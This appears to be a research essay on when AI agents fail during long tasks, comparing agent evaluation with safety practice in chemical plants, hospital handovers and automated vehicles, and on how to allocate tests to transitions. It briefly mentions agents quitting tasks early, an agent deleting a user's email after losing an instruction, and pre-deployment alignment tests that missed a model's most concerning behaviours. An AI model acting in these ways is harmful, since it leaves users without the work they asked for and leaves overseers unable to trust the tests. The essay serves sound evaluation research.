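AI agents fail more often on longer tasks, roughly as if they ran the same small risk in every minute of work. Failures could still cluster at transitions, because success rates on tasks of different lengths don't show when an agent fails during a task. Ten risky moments with no risk in between would produce almost the same curve of success rate against task length. The few studies that examine what happens during a run find that some errors cluster at identifiable events, such as when the agent guesses too early what the user wants, while others build up during steady repetition.

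### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon, or T50, is the length of task at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that T50 is not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

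The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, and a survival curve S(t) gives the share of runs that have not failed by time t. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's hazard rate is about constant per minute of human work. Success would then fall like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope, with T50 as the half-life:

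S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

If the failure rate is constant, setting S(t), the chance of success on a task of length t, to 0.8 gives t = T50 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, so the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant failure rate also means that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

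Time horizons have grown much longer since then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

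### Risky moments can look like a steady risk

Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of failing at each of ten transitions and never fails between them. It finishes 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, of its runs. If the transitions come every 12 minutes and the task is longer, half the runs fail within about 13.5 transitions, a half-life of about 2.7 hours. The share of runs still going drops only at the transitions, but a smooth constant-hazard curve stays within 5 percentage points of it.

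METR's data could not reveal steps that small. In a research note on its methods, METR (2026) estimated that 80 per cent of individual timed attempts by people fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A task recorded as an hour long might take 20 minutes or three hours. Ord explains the constant hazard as the result of a long series of subtasks that must all succeed, and the risk could easily lie in moving from one subtask to the next.

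The curve rules out one kind of clustering, in which agents fail only while setting up or handing in their work, with the same risk on every task. Every task has one beginning and one end, so an eight-hour task would then be no harder than a ten-minute one.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time was 4 to 6 times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50 per cent of the time. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, it would be 3.1 times shorter, so agents did worse on short tasks than their 50 per cent lengths implied.

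In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant hazard. He was persuaded by another researcher's fit of a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what a k of 0.6 means for an agent's chance of success.

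| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of T50 | 84% | 74% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% |
| Twice T50 | 25% | 35% |
| Four times T50 | 6% | 20% |

With a k of 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the agent doubles its progress. If that happened within each task, agents would be most likely to fail just after starting, as a plant is during startup.

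The choice of curve matters most where users need high reliability. An agent with a 27-hour half-life and a constant hazard would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of 23 minutes. If k were 0.6, the task length would fall to about a minute and a half. Ord points out that METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

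A few slips on trivial tasks also have a large effect on the fit. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from roughly ten to about four, so much of the apparent early risk came from failures on short tasks, which are weak evidence about the first 15 minutes of a long one.

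### Easy tasks outlast hard ones

Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. This would happen, for example, if an agent worked on equal numbers of easy tasks, with a 10 per cent chance of failure in each hour, and hard tasks, with a 50 per cent chance.

| Hour | Easy tasks surviving | Hard tasks surviving | All tasks surviving | Failures in that hour, among runs still going |
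|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The failure rate almost halves because most of the hard tasks have failed by the fourth hour and nearly all the remaining runs are on easy tasks. The agent itself hasn't become any safer. Ord warned about this in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

METR's tasks certainly differ in difficulty, even when they take people a similar amount of time. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a task's length alone set its chance of success, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only 3 to 7 per cent of the time,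 but this happened on about two-thirds of these tasks.

Success rates can differ just as much between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for agents doing AI research. Without help, the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

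The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, though difficulty rose steadily outside that range. An analyst who treated the 30-minute tasks as longer versions of the 2-minute ones could wrongly conclude that AI agents almost never fail between the second minute and the thirtieth.

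Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that in a standard model where each task has its own difficulty, a k of 0.6 fitted to the curve is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within the tasks. The hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and collecting more tasks would not settle which.

### Running the same task twice

Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs. Suppose an agent succeeds once on a task of length t with probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's difficulty and s is a fixed scale. It succeeds twice in a row with the square of that probability, e^(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also its chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Requiring two successes is therefore like making the task twice as long if the hazard is constant (k = 1), 3.2 times as long if k is 0.6, and 1.4 times as long if k is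 2.

In METR's newer data, the median model's factor was about 1.6, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao found no statistically significant fall in hazard for any model in the main analyses. For nine of the ten most capable models, the factor was significantly below 2. But when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, the factor was not significantly below 2 for any of the ten.

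Even a solid result could mean either that the agent's mistakes compound as it works or that longer tasks are harder per minute from the start. Zhao's method assumes that difficulty is unrelated to length, and researchers can't test this assumption with METR's data because no task appears at more than one length. To test it, they would have to cut the same task off at several points and run each version many times. For now, there is no good evidence that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, and only weak evidence that it rises.

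### Looking inside failed runs

A more direct approach is to find the step at which each failed run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) attempts this for systems in which several agents work together. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The researchers asked language models to find this step by reading the whole log at once, by going through it step by step until they found a mistake, or by repeatedly splitting the log in half and choosing the half that contained the mistake.

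The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2 per cent. A chart of when errors occur, based on such judgements, would have been mostly wrong, though newer models may do better. The definition also favours early steps. If an agent misreads a file at step 3 and overlooks an obvious warning at step 40, correcting either error might save the run, but only the one at step 3 counts.

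*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids such judgements by recording the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode, which is clear from the log. For each of 20 steps, a statistical model estimates the chance that an agent still running will stop there. Each step has its own baseline, so the risk can rise, fall or jump between steps. The same method would work for errors in ordinary tasks if someone could reliably identify the step at which each error occurred.

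METR's original paper included a study of transcripts from failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from 2023, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. Of 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model, only 2 involved such repetition, but in 16 the agent gave up or finished too soon. Deciding to stop is an identifiable event that can come at any point in a run. The samples are small, and the proportions are probably different for newer models.

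Some errors occur without a triggering event. In one of the controlled experiments that Zhao cites, Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the information they needed, then had them repeat the same simple step many times. Accuracy per step still fell as the run went on, partly because the models made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. This decline during steady running is the clearest evidence here against the view that agents fail mainly at transitions.

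### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code. When a simulated user revealed the request piece by piece, performance was 39 per cent lower on average than when the models received the whole request at once. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but results varied much more from one attempt to the next.

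Splitting a request over just two turns was enough to cause a drop, while giving a model all the pieces in one message did little harm, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain it. Models often proposed a full answer before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept those assumptions when later messages contradicted them. Models that made their first attempt early did much worse than those that waited.

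*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in performance to models misunderstanding what users mean, rather than to a lack of ability. A method designed to prevent these misunderstandings significantly reduced the drop across a range of models. If this explanation is right, the risk of failure depends on how many times a model has to guess what the user wants, which neither minutes nor turns would measure well.

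An error can come long before anyone notices it, as with the wrong autopilot mode in cruise. A model that guesses wrong in its first reply may not produce a visibly bad result until its last reply, and an agent that loses an instruction when its context is compacted can work normally for hours before the instruction matters.

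## How do older industries check transitions before they happen?

Chemical companies write out the steps of a startup or shutdown in advance and check them for mistakes, and many hospitals use a fixed format when one doctor hands patients over to another. These checks find many problems, but there is much less evidence that they prevent harm. The best evidence, from hospitals, is mixed. AI developers' safety frameworks include checks similar to those a plant makes before a startup, but little on transitions in the middle of a task.

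### Seven phases and two reviews

The main US rule on chemical accidents at work, 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992. As eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* sets out, employers who hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must have written procedures for seven operating phases:

- initial startup
- normal operations
- temporary operations
- emergency shutdown, including when to begin one and who is responsible
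- emergency operations
- normal shutdown
- startup after an emergency shutdown or a turnaround (a long planned stop for maintenance)

Employers must certify every year that these procedures are current and accurate.

Equipment switching isn't on the list, though it accounted for 9 of the 100 large losses that Jarvis and Goddard studied. An employer could cover it under normal or temporary operations, but could easily overlook it.

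The rule also requires a pre-startup safety review for new plants and significant modifications. Before any dangerous chemicals go in, the employer has to confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place, operators have finished their training, and someone has dealt with the hazards found earlier. Restarting an unmodified plant doesn't require this review. A standby vessel that has slowly filled with propane doesn't require one either, because its design is still the same.

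Management of change requires an employer to review any change to chemicals, equipment or procedures before making it. The review covers the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last, who must authorise it, and which procedures need rewriting. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", a new part that meets the original design specification.

People can make a dangerous change without thinking of it as one. In November 2014, workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, were trying to clear a pipe blocked during a shutdown. They warmed it with hot water and opened valves into a vent system, without a management of change review. When the blockage dissolved, a toxic liquid flowed through the vents into a building, and four people died. According to EPA, a review might have identified the danger. But the company's 2011 hazard analysis had already listed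 these blockages as a hazard and made no recommendations, so another review might not have helped.

### Walking through a procedure

The rule requires employers to analyse the hazards of each process and update the analysis at least every five years. One common method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant's piping drawings one section at a time and combines quantities such as flow and pressure with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, for example, the team asks what could stop the water, what would happen next, and what would protect the plant.

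A drawing shows how the pipes connect, but not the order in which people open the valves. Clarke complains that many sites concentrate their HAZOPs on steady running.

In Chemical Processing, Ostrowski and Keim describe a version of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) that ExxonMobil developed for transient operations. Conventional HAZOPs usually found far fewer new problems after two or three rounds, so the company added a study of procedures after the second round. The team chooses procedures by reviewing past incidents, employees' worries, and undocumented risky jobs. Ostrowski and Keim recommend including two operators, preferably from different shifts, who know how people actually do the work.

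The team divides each procedure into short sequences and asks whether a deficiency in a sequence could have serious consequences. If so, it asks the same question about each step and examines the risky ones using 20 guide words, including "who", "what", "when" and "how long". It also tours the plant for two to four hours to check practical matters, such as whether operators can find and reach the valves.

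Suppose a draft procedure for bringing a standby heat exchanger into service has three steps: check that the exchanger is ready, open the hot-water valves, then open the propane valves. A HAZOP of the exchanger in normal use might find that the relief system protects it from high pressure. But until the propane valves open, the exchanger is cut off from that system, as it was at Geismar. A mistake during this time could burst the exchanger, so the HAZOP team examines each step of the procedure.

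| Guide word | Problem the team might find | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Two operators could each assume that the other has checked the propane valves | Make one named person responsible |
| What | "Ready" doesn't say what should be inside the exchanger | Test the contents first |
| When | The hot water arrives while the propane valves are shut | Open the propane valves first |
| How long | Nothing says how gradually to let in the hot water | Set a minimum warming time |

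Swapping the last two steps would connect the exchanger to the relief system before any heat arrived. An operator could still do the steps in the wrong order, so the team might also recommend an interlock, or a relief valve on the exchanger itself.

In late 2008, ExxonMobil analysed about 1,200 findings from 27 of these studies, or roughly 44 per study. A finding can be anything from an unclear sentence to a missing piece of equipment, so the total doesn't measure how many accidents the studies prevented. Ostrowski and Keim don't compare accident rates before and after the studies, or estimate how many of the problems another conventional HAZOP would have found. Serious accidents are so rare at any one site that a company would need data from many sites over many years to detect an improvement.

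### Do better handovers protect patients?

Hospitals are a better place to measure whether a transition check works, because they have many handovers and many errors. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced a format called I-PASS for shift changes at nine children's hospital programmes in the US and Canada. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. Doctors also received training and feedback, so the study did not test the format alone.

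The researchers compared six months before the change with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions in all.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent, while handovers took about as long as before. The rate of unpreventable harm barely changed, which suggests that the researchers weren't simply finding fewer problems of every kind in the second period. But there were no control hospitals, and the nurses who searched for errors knew which period they were in. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. Excluding the site with the largest fall, the overall reduction was 17 per cent.

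In a larger follow-up, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at 32 hospitals and asked doctors how often a poor handover had harmed a patient. Reports of both major and minor harm fell by 47 per cent. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20 to 66 per cent. This is weaker evidence about harm than the 2014 study, because the doctors reporting the results had just been trained to use I-PASS. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that teaches it, although they designed the study before the company existed.

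*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found only two randomised trials of I-PASS, and neither showed a significant improvement in patients' outcomes. In one, carried out in six Argentine children's intensive care units, there were 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without I-PASS. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 26 per cent reduction to a 34 per cent increase, so the 30 per cent reduction in the 2014 study lies just outside it. Intensive care staff may already have been more careful about handovers than staff on ordinary wards.

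*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) also found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions, even though handovers were still more complete 18 months after the intervention. Many other things affect whether a patient returns to hospital, so a modest benefit could easily go undetected in this kind of outcome.

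AHRQ concluded with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm, but noted that almost all the favourable evidence comes from its developers. AHRQ raised its certainty rating from low to moderate partly because similar practices had worked in fields such as air travel, so the rating is not fully independent evidence that aviation's methods work elsewhere. I-PASS clearly makes handovers more complete and probably prevents some errors, but a hospital that adopts it today should expect preventable harm to fall by less than 30 per cent.

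### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself but may need the driver to take over. The car must issue a "transition demand" when it detects a problem it can't handle or is about to reach the end of a suitable road, and it keeps driving while it waits for a response. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally a gentle stop. Unless there is a severe fault, this can't begin until at least ten seconds after the demand. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit.

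Ten seconds would be enough for most of the drivers Eriksson and Stanton tested. If a driver takes longer, the car begins to stop rather than just switching off. The ten-second rule does less about the unsteady steering that often follows a takeover, because the car can hand over as soon as the driver takes control.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted broader rules for fully automated driving systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules rely heavily on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel Global Technical Regulation also requires virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after cars go on sale. Draft guidance on the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers normal,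 critical and failure situations, and how the system and its users interact.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also requires a safety case. It lists many things that companies might forget, including operation with failed equipment, maintenance and software updates. A company has to address the items that apply or explain why it hasn't, but the standard sets no general pass mark for how well a vehicle must drive.

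A fixed rule such as the ten-second minimum is easy to test, but it covers only the transitions its writers thought of. A safety case can cover others if the manufacturer thinks of them. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was making a planned transition to a safer place. A safety case would have helped only if someone had asked what would happen if a person were under the car. Monitoring after release can reveal problems that everyone missed, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

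### Would these checks work for AI?

ExxonMobil's method needs a written procedure, and the lane-keeping rule needs a known list of modes. An AI agent often makes up its procedure as it goes, so nobody can review every step beforehand. But developers write the software around the agent, which determines when context compaction happens, what goes into the summary, and what the agent does when a user tells it to stop. A team could review that software much as it would review the startup of a heat exchanger. It would ask which instructions must survive compaction ("what") and who checks that they did ("who").

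Structured handovers need less advance knowledge, because the same headings can be used for any patient. Typical compaction prompts already have items for the state of the work and the next steps, which resemble I-PASS's patient summary and action list. They usually have no equivalent of the last step, in which the receiver repeats back what they have understood. An agent could repeat back the user's standing instructions, but it would have to check them against the original messages, because repeating a faulty summary accurately would not reveal its errors.

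Management of change doesn't require a list of modes either, but it exempts replacements in kind, such as a new pump that meets the old pump's specification. That exemption would be risky for AI because, although a new model may accept the same inputs and cost the same, nobody has a specification of the old model's behaviour complete enough to show that the new one is equivalent.

Some AI safety frameworks contain a form of management of change. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing one, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment when a model had become notably more capable or had accumulated six months' worth of improvements. The second condition resembles the five-year update of a plant's hazard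 analysis. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to update a model's safety report if its tools or uses change materially.

These documents focus on very severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, so a lost instruction that leads an agent to delete someone's email would not normally count as one. None of the three includes specific checks for context compaction or for a change of model halfway through a task. Companies may still work on such problems outside their frameworks, as OpenAI did when it trained models to remember instructions on long runs.

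Before its staff used Claude Mythos Preview in their agent tools, Anthropic ran alignment tests that are probably the closest AI equivalent of a pre-startup review. A plant's review can check equipment against its design and confirm that operators have finished their training. But Anthropic's team had to discover how the model behaved, and its tests missed the most concerning behaviours.

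## How much of the testing of an AI system should go to transitions?

The right share depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose that 5 per cent of an agent's tasks include a transition, such as a context compaction, and that 2 per cent of those tasks fail, compared with 0.1 per cent of tasks without one. Transitions should get 5 per cent of the tests if the aim is to reproduce ordinary use, and 19 per cent if the aim is to measure the overall failure rate. If the aim is to measure harm, and a failed transition does five times as much harm as another failure, they should get 54 per cent. Showing that each kind of transition is safe takes thousands of trials of that kind, however rarely it occurs.

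### Testing in proportion to use

An operational profile describes how often each mode, input and transition occurs in real use. John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs explained how to build one in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). The tester lists what the system does, estimates the probability of each operation, and divides the tests in the same proportions. Musa's 1999 slides give the example of a telephone system in which fax calls have a probability of 0.15 and therefore receive 15 per cent of the test cases (*Allocate test cases to operations based on operational profile*).

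If a deadline cuts testing short, the operations people use most will still have been tested the most. The failure rate in the tests is also a direct estimate of the failure rate in use.

A list of operations can easily leave out the changes between them. Trammell (1999), in *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*, describes usage models, which list the states of use and the transitions allowed between them, with a probability for each transition. A program can then generate tests by moving from state to state at random, so that transitions occur in the tests about as often as they do for users.

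Testing transitions only as often as they occur in use may be too seldom to learn much about them. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, gives the example of a part of a program that gets 1 per cent of the use and fails in 10 per cent of those uses. If that part gets 10 of 1,000 tests, in proportion to its use, there is a 35 per cent chance of seeing no failures. With 100 tests of that part, there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing between 6 and 15 failures. Littlewood and Strigini add that code for recovering from exceptional conditions, such as a hardware failure, is often tested too lightly in this way. Most fallbacks depend on such code.

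### Measuring the failure rate with fewer tests

In stratified sampling, the tester divides use into groups, tests each group separately and combines the results. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 for dividing a fixed number of tests so that the combined estimate is as precise as possible. When each test either passes or fails, a group's best share is proportional to

w × √(p(1 − p))

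where w is the group's share of use and p is its probability of failure. The square root is the standard deviation of a single result. It is small when nearly every test has the same outcome, because a few tests are then enough to get close to the true rate.

| | With a transition | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use (w) | 5% | 95% |
| Failure probability (p) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share of all failures | 51% | 49% |
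| w × √(p(1 − p)) | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Best share of tests | 19% | 81% |

The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 2 per cent for transitions plus 0.95 × 0.1 per cent for steady running, or 0.195 per cent. Steady running gets most of the tests because an error in its estimated failure rate has a weight of 0.95 in this sum, compared with 0.05 for an error in the transition rate.

Giving transitions 51 per cent of the tests, to match their share of the failures, is no better than giving them 5 per cent. With 10,000 tests, either choice leaves a margin of error of about 0.086 percentage points, compared with 0.073 at the best share. Littlewood and Strigini make the mistake of matching tests to failures because their version of the rule uses p(1 − p) without the square root.

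With the best share of tests going to transitions, about 7,100 tests would be as precise as 10,000 divided in proportion to use, a saving of 29 per cent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found an average saving of 22.9 per cent on four question-answering benchmarks. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers differed in meaning, and used its consistency to decide how many questions from each group to put to the larger model. Their experiments didn't involve transitions but suggest that savings of this size are realistic for AI models.

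The rule depends on failure rates that testers don't know in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluations, proposes a small pilot test to estimate the spread of results, followed by a second round that uses the rule. The pilot can mislead when failures are rare. In our example, 500 pilot tests of steady running have a 61 per cent chance of producing no failures. The estimated spread is then zero, and the rule assigns steady running no further tests. Liu and his co-authors add a constant to every group's figure to prevent this. The method in *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead adjusts the shares as results come in and keeps testing groups whose spread is uncertain.

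A bad guess about where failures occur can add more tests than the rule saves. If testers wrongly believed that steady running almost never failed and gave it only 10 per cent of the tests, they would need nearly five times as many tests as with proportional testing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that common beliefs about which parts of a program are risky have often been misleading. They suggest that keeping to the operational profile may be best for software that should be extremely reliable and that the buyer will accept only if it passes every test.

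### Harm and cost

*More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014) describes a version of Musa's method that divides tests by how critical each operation is as well as by how often people use it. An agent that fails after a compaction might delete an inbox, while an ordinary failure might produce a badly formatted table.

If a failed transition does five times as much harm as other failures, the figure for transitions in the formula rises from 0.007 to 0.035, and their best share of tests rises to 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.030), or 54 per cent. Transitions then account for 84 per cent of the expected harm. The choice of share also matters much more than before, because testing in proportion to use would take six times as many tests as the best share to measure the harm equally well. These figures assume that every failed transition does equal harm. If a few cause most of the harm, the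 results vary more and transitions need a still larger share.

Tests of transitions can also be expensive, because an agent has to fill its context window before a natural compaction occurs. When costs differ, the statistics teaching site Stat Trek divides the best number of tests for each group by the square root of the cost per test. If a transition test costs nine times as much as an ordinary one, the best share for measuring the overall failure rate falls from 19 to 7 per cent of the tests, but those tests take 41 per cent of the money. A company that reports how much of its testing goes to transitions should therefore say whether it means tests or spending.

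### Correcting for the extra transitions

Testing transitions more often than they occur makes a system look worse than it is, unless the tester corrects for it. Suppose 1,900 of 10,000 tests include a transition and 38 of them fail, while 8 of the other 8,100 fail. The raw failure rate is 46 in 10,000, or 0.46 per cent, more than twice the true rate. The correction is to weight each group's failure rate by its share of real use:

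0.05 × (38 ÷ 1,900) + 0.95 × (8 ÷ 8,100) = 0.194 per cent

The estimate is now unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the tester repeated the exercise many times. A single estimate can still be far from the true rate if the weights are extreme. If steady running had only 100 of the 10,000 tests, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none of those 100 failed, giving an estimate of about 0.1 per cent. A single failure would push the estimate above 1 per cent, so hardly any individual estimate would be close to the true rate of 0.195 per cent.

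The correction also depends on knowing how often transitions occur in use. If they occur in 10 per cent of tasks rather than the assumed 5, the overall failure rate is 0.29 per cent, and more testing won't reveal the error. The tester can, however, reuse the two separate rates for customers with different habits. A customer whose long jobs trigger a transition in 20 per cent of tasks should expect a failure rate of 0.48 per cent, provided each kind of task fails as often as it did in the tests.

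### What car makers' tests show

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) used the same correction to speed up tests of how automated cars respond when a human driver cuts in front of them. They built a statistical model of the speeds, gaps and closing times in 403,581 lane changes recorded on real roads. Then they changed the model's probabilities to make dangerous cut-ins much more frequent, and ran a simulated car through them.

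They corrected the results by multiplying each crash by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that cut-in in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. If a certain kind of cut-in is one in 10,000 on the road and one in 10 in the simulation, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. The method reached its estimates 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulating ordinary driving, so 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million real miles.

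This is a much larger gain than the 29 per cent in our example, partly because crashes are much rarer and partly because the researchers could predict which cut-ins were dangerous. A developer could likewise test an AI agent with more compactions, withdrawn permissions and interrupted jobs than occur in normal use. But correcting the results would require a good record of how often those events happen in real sessions, and nobody understands what makes a compaction dangerous as well as engineers understand the danger of short gaps between cars.

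Oversampling can also reveal unforeseen faults. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested an open-source driving program in simulated traffic with extra dangerous events. After correcting for the extra events, they estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times the rate for human drivers. They also found that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault the developers then fixed.

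Commercial systems fail less often, so random testing may find nothing. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two search methods that found failures in an automated truck system when random tests had found none. The researchers then looked for patterns in the failed runs and identified the moments that most influenced the outcome. A similar analysis of agents' failures could show whether the decisive moments come near transitions, though language model inputs are much harder to compare than truck movements.

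Concentrating tests on transitions also risks neglecting ordinary conditions. The Michigan team behind the roundabout finding cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Because this figure is a share of crashes, it doesn't show that ordinary driving is riskier per mile. But a company that tested only dangerous cut-ins could miss the causes of most of its crashes. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) likewise criticises test methods that neglect normal operating conditions.

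### Thirty transitions, and the ones nobody listed

So far the example has used one failure rate for all transitions. A system with six modes can have 30 different transitions, since each mode can lead to five others. One of them could fail often even if the average failure rate is low.

The number of trials needed to show that a transition is safe doesn't depend on how often people use it. If a transition fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this drops to 5 per cent after about 3,000 trials. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a transition fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 90,000 for all 30 transitions.

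Even a very good system would probably fail some of the 90,000 trials. If each transition failed once in 10,000 attempts, a tenth of the allowed rate, we would still expect nine failures. Some faults also depend on what happened before the transition, and six modes allow 150 sequences of two transitions and 750 of three.

Developers can reduce these numbers by ruling out transitions that the software doesn't allow and grouping those that use the same code. For example, they might count all compactions in a product as one kind, whatever the agent was working on. That assumes the agent's work doesn't affect the risk, which developers could check with a smaller set of varied tests. Even then, a company would probably have to reserve the full 3,000 trials for transitions that could do serious harm.

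A tester can't sample a mode that isn't on the list. The programmers of the Cruise car apparently had no rule for a person underneath it. Even very rare situations can matter if they are bad enough. If one task in 1,000 put our agent into an unlisted mode in which it failed half the time, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.195 to about 0.245 per cent. Logs of real use can help testers find unlisted modes if the software flags every session that doesn't fit a known one.

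Concentrating on transitions also leaves less time for long runs, which are the only way to find some faults. Pipes corrode mostly during normal operation, and a program that gradually uses up its computer's memory might crash only after 200 hours. A thousand one-hour tests that each begin with a restart would never reveal that fault. However, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a tester who can do only a few long runs might, by chance, choose ones that are all unusually easy or unusually hard.

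### Forcing a transition in paired runs

A test that takes far fewer resources can show whether a transition makes things worse. The tester runs an agent to a certain point, saves everything, and continues from there several times, with a forced transition in some copies and none in the others. Because the copies have the same files, task and history, the difficulty of the task can't explain a difference between them.

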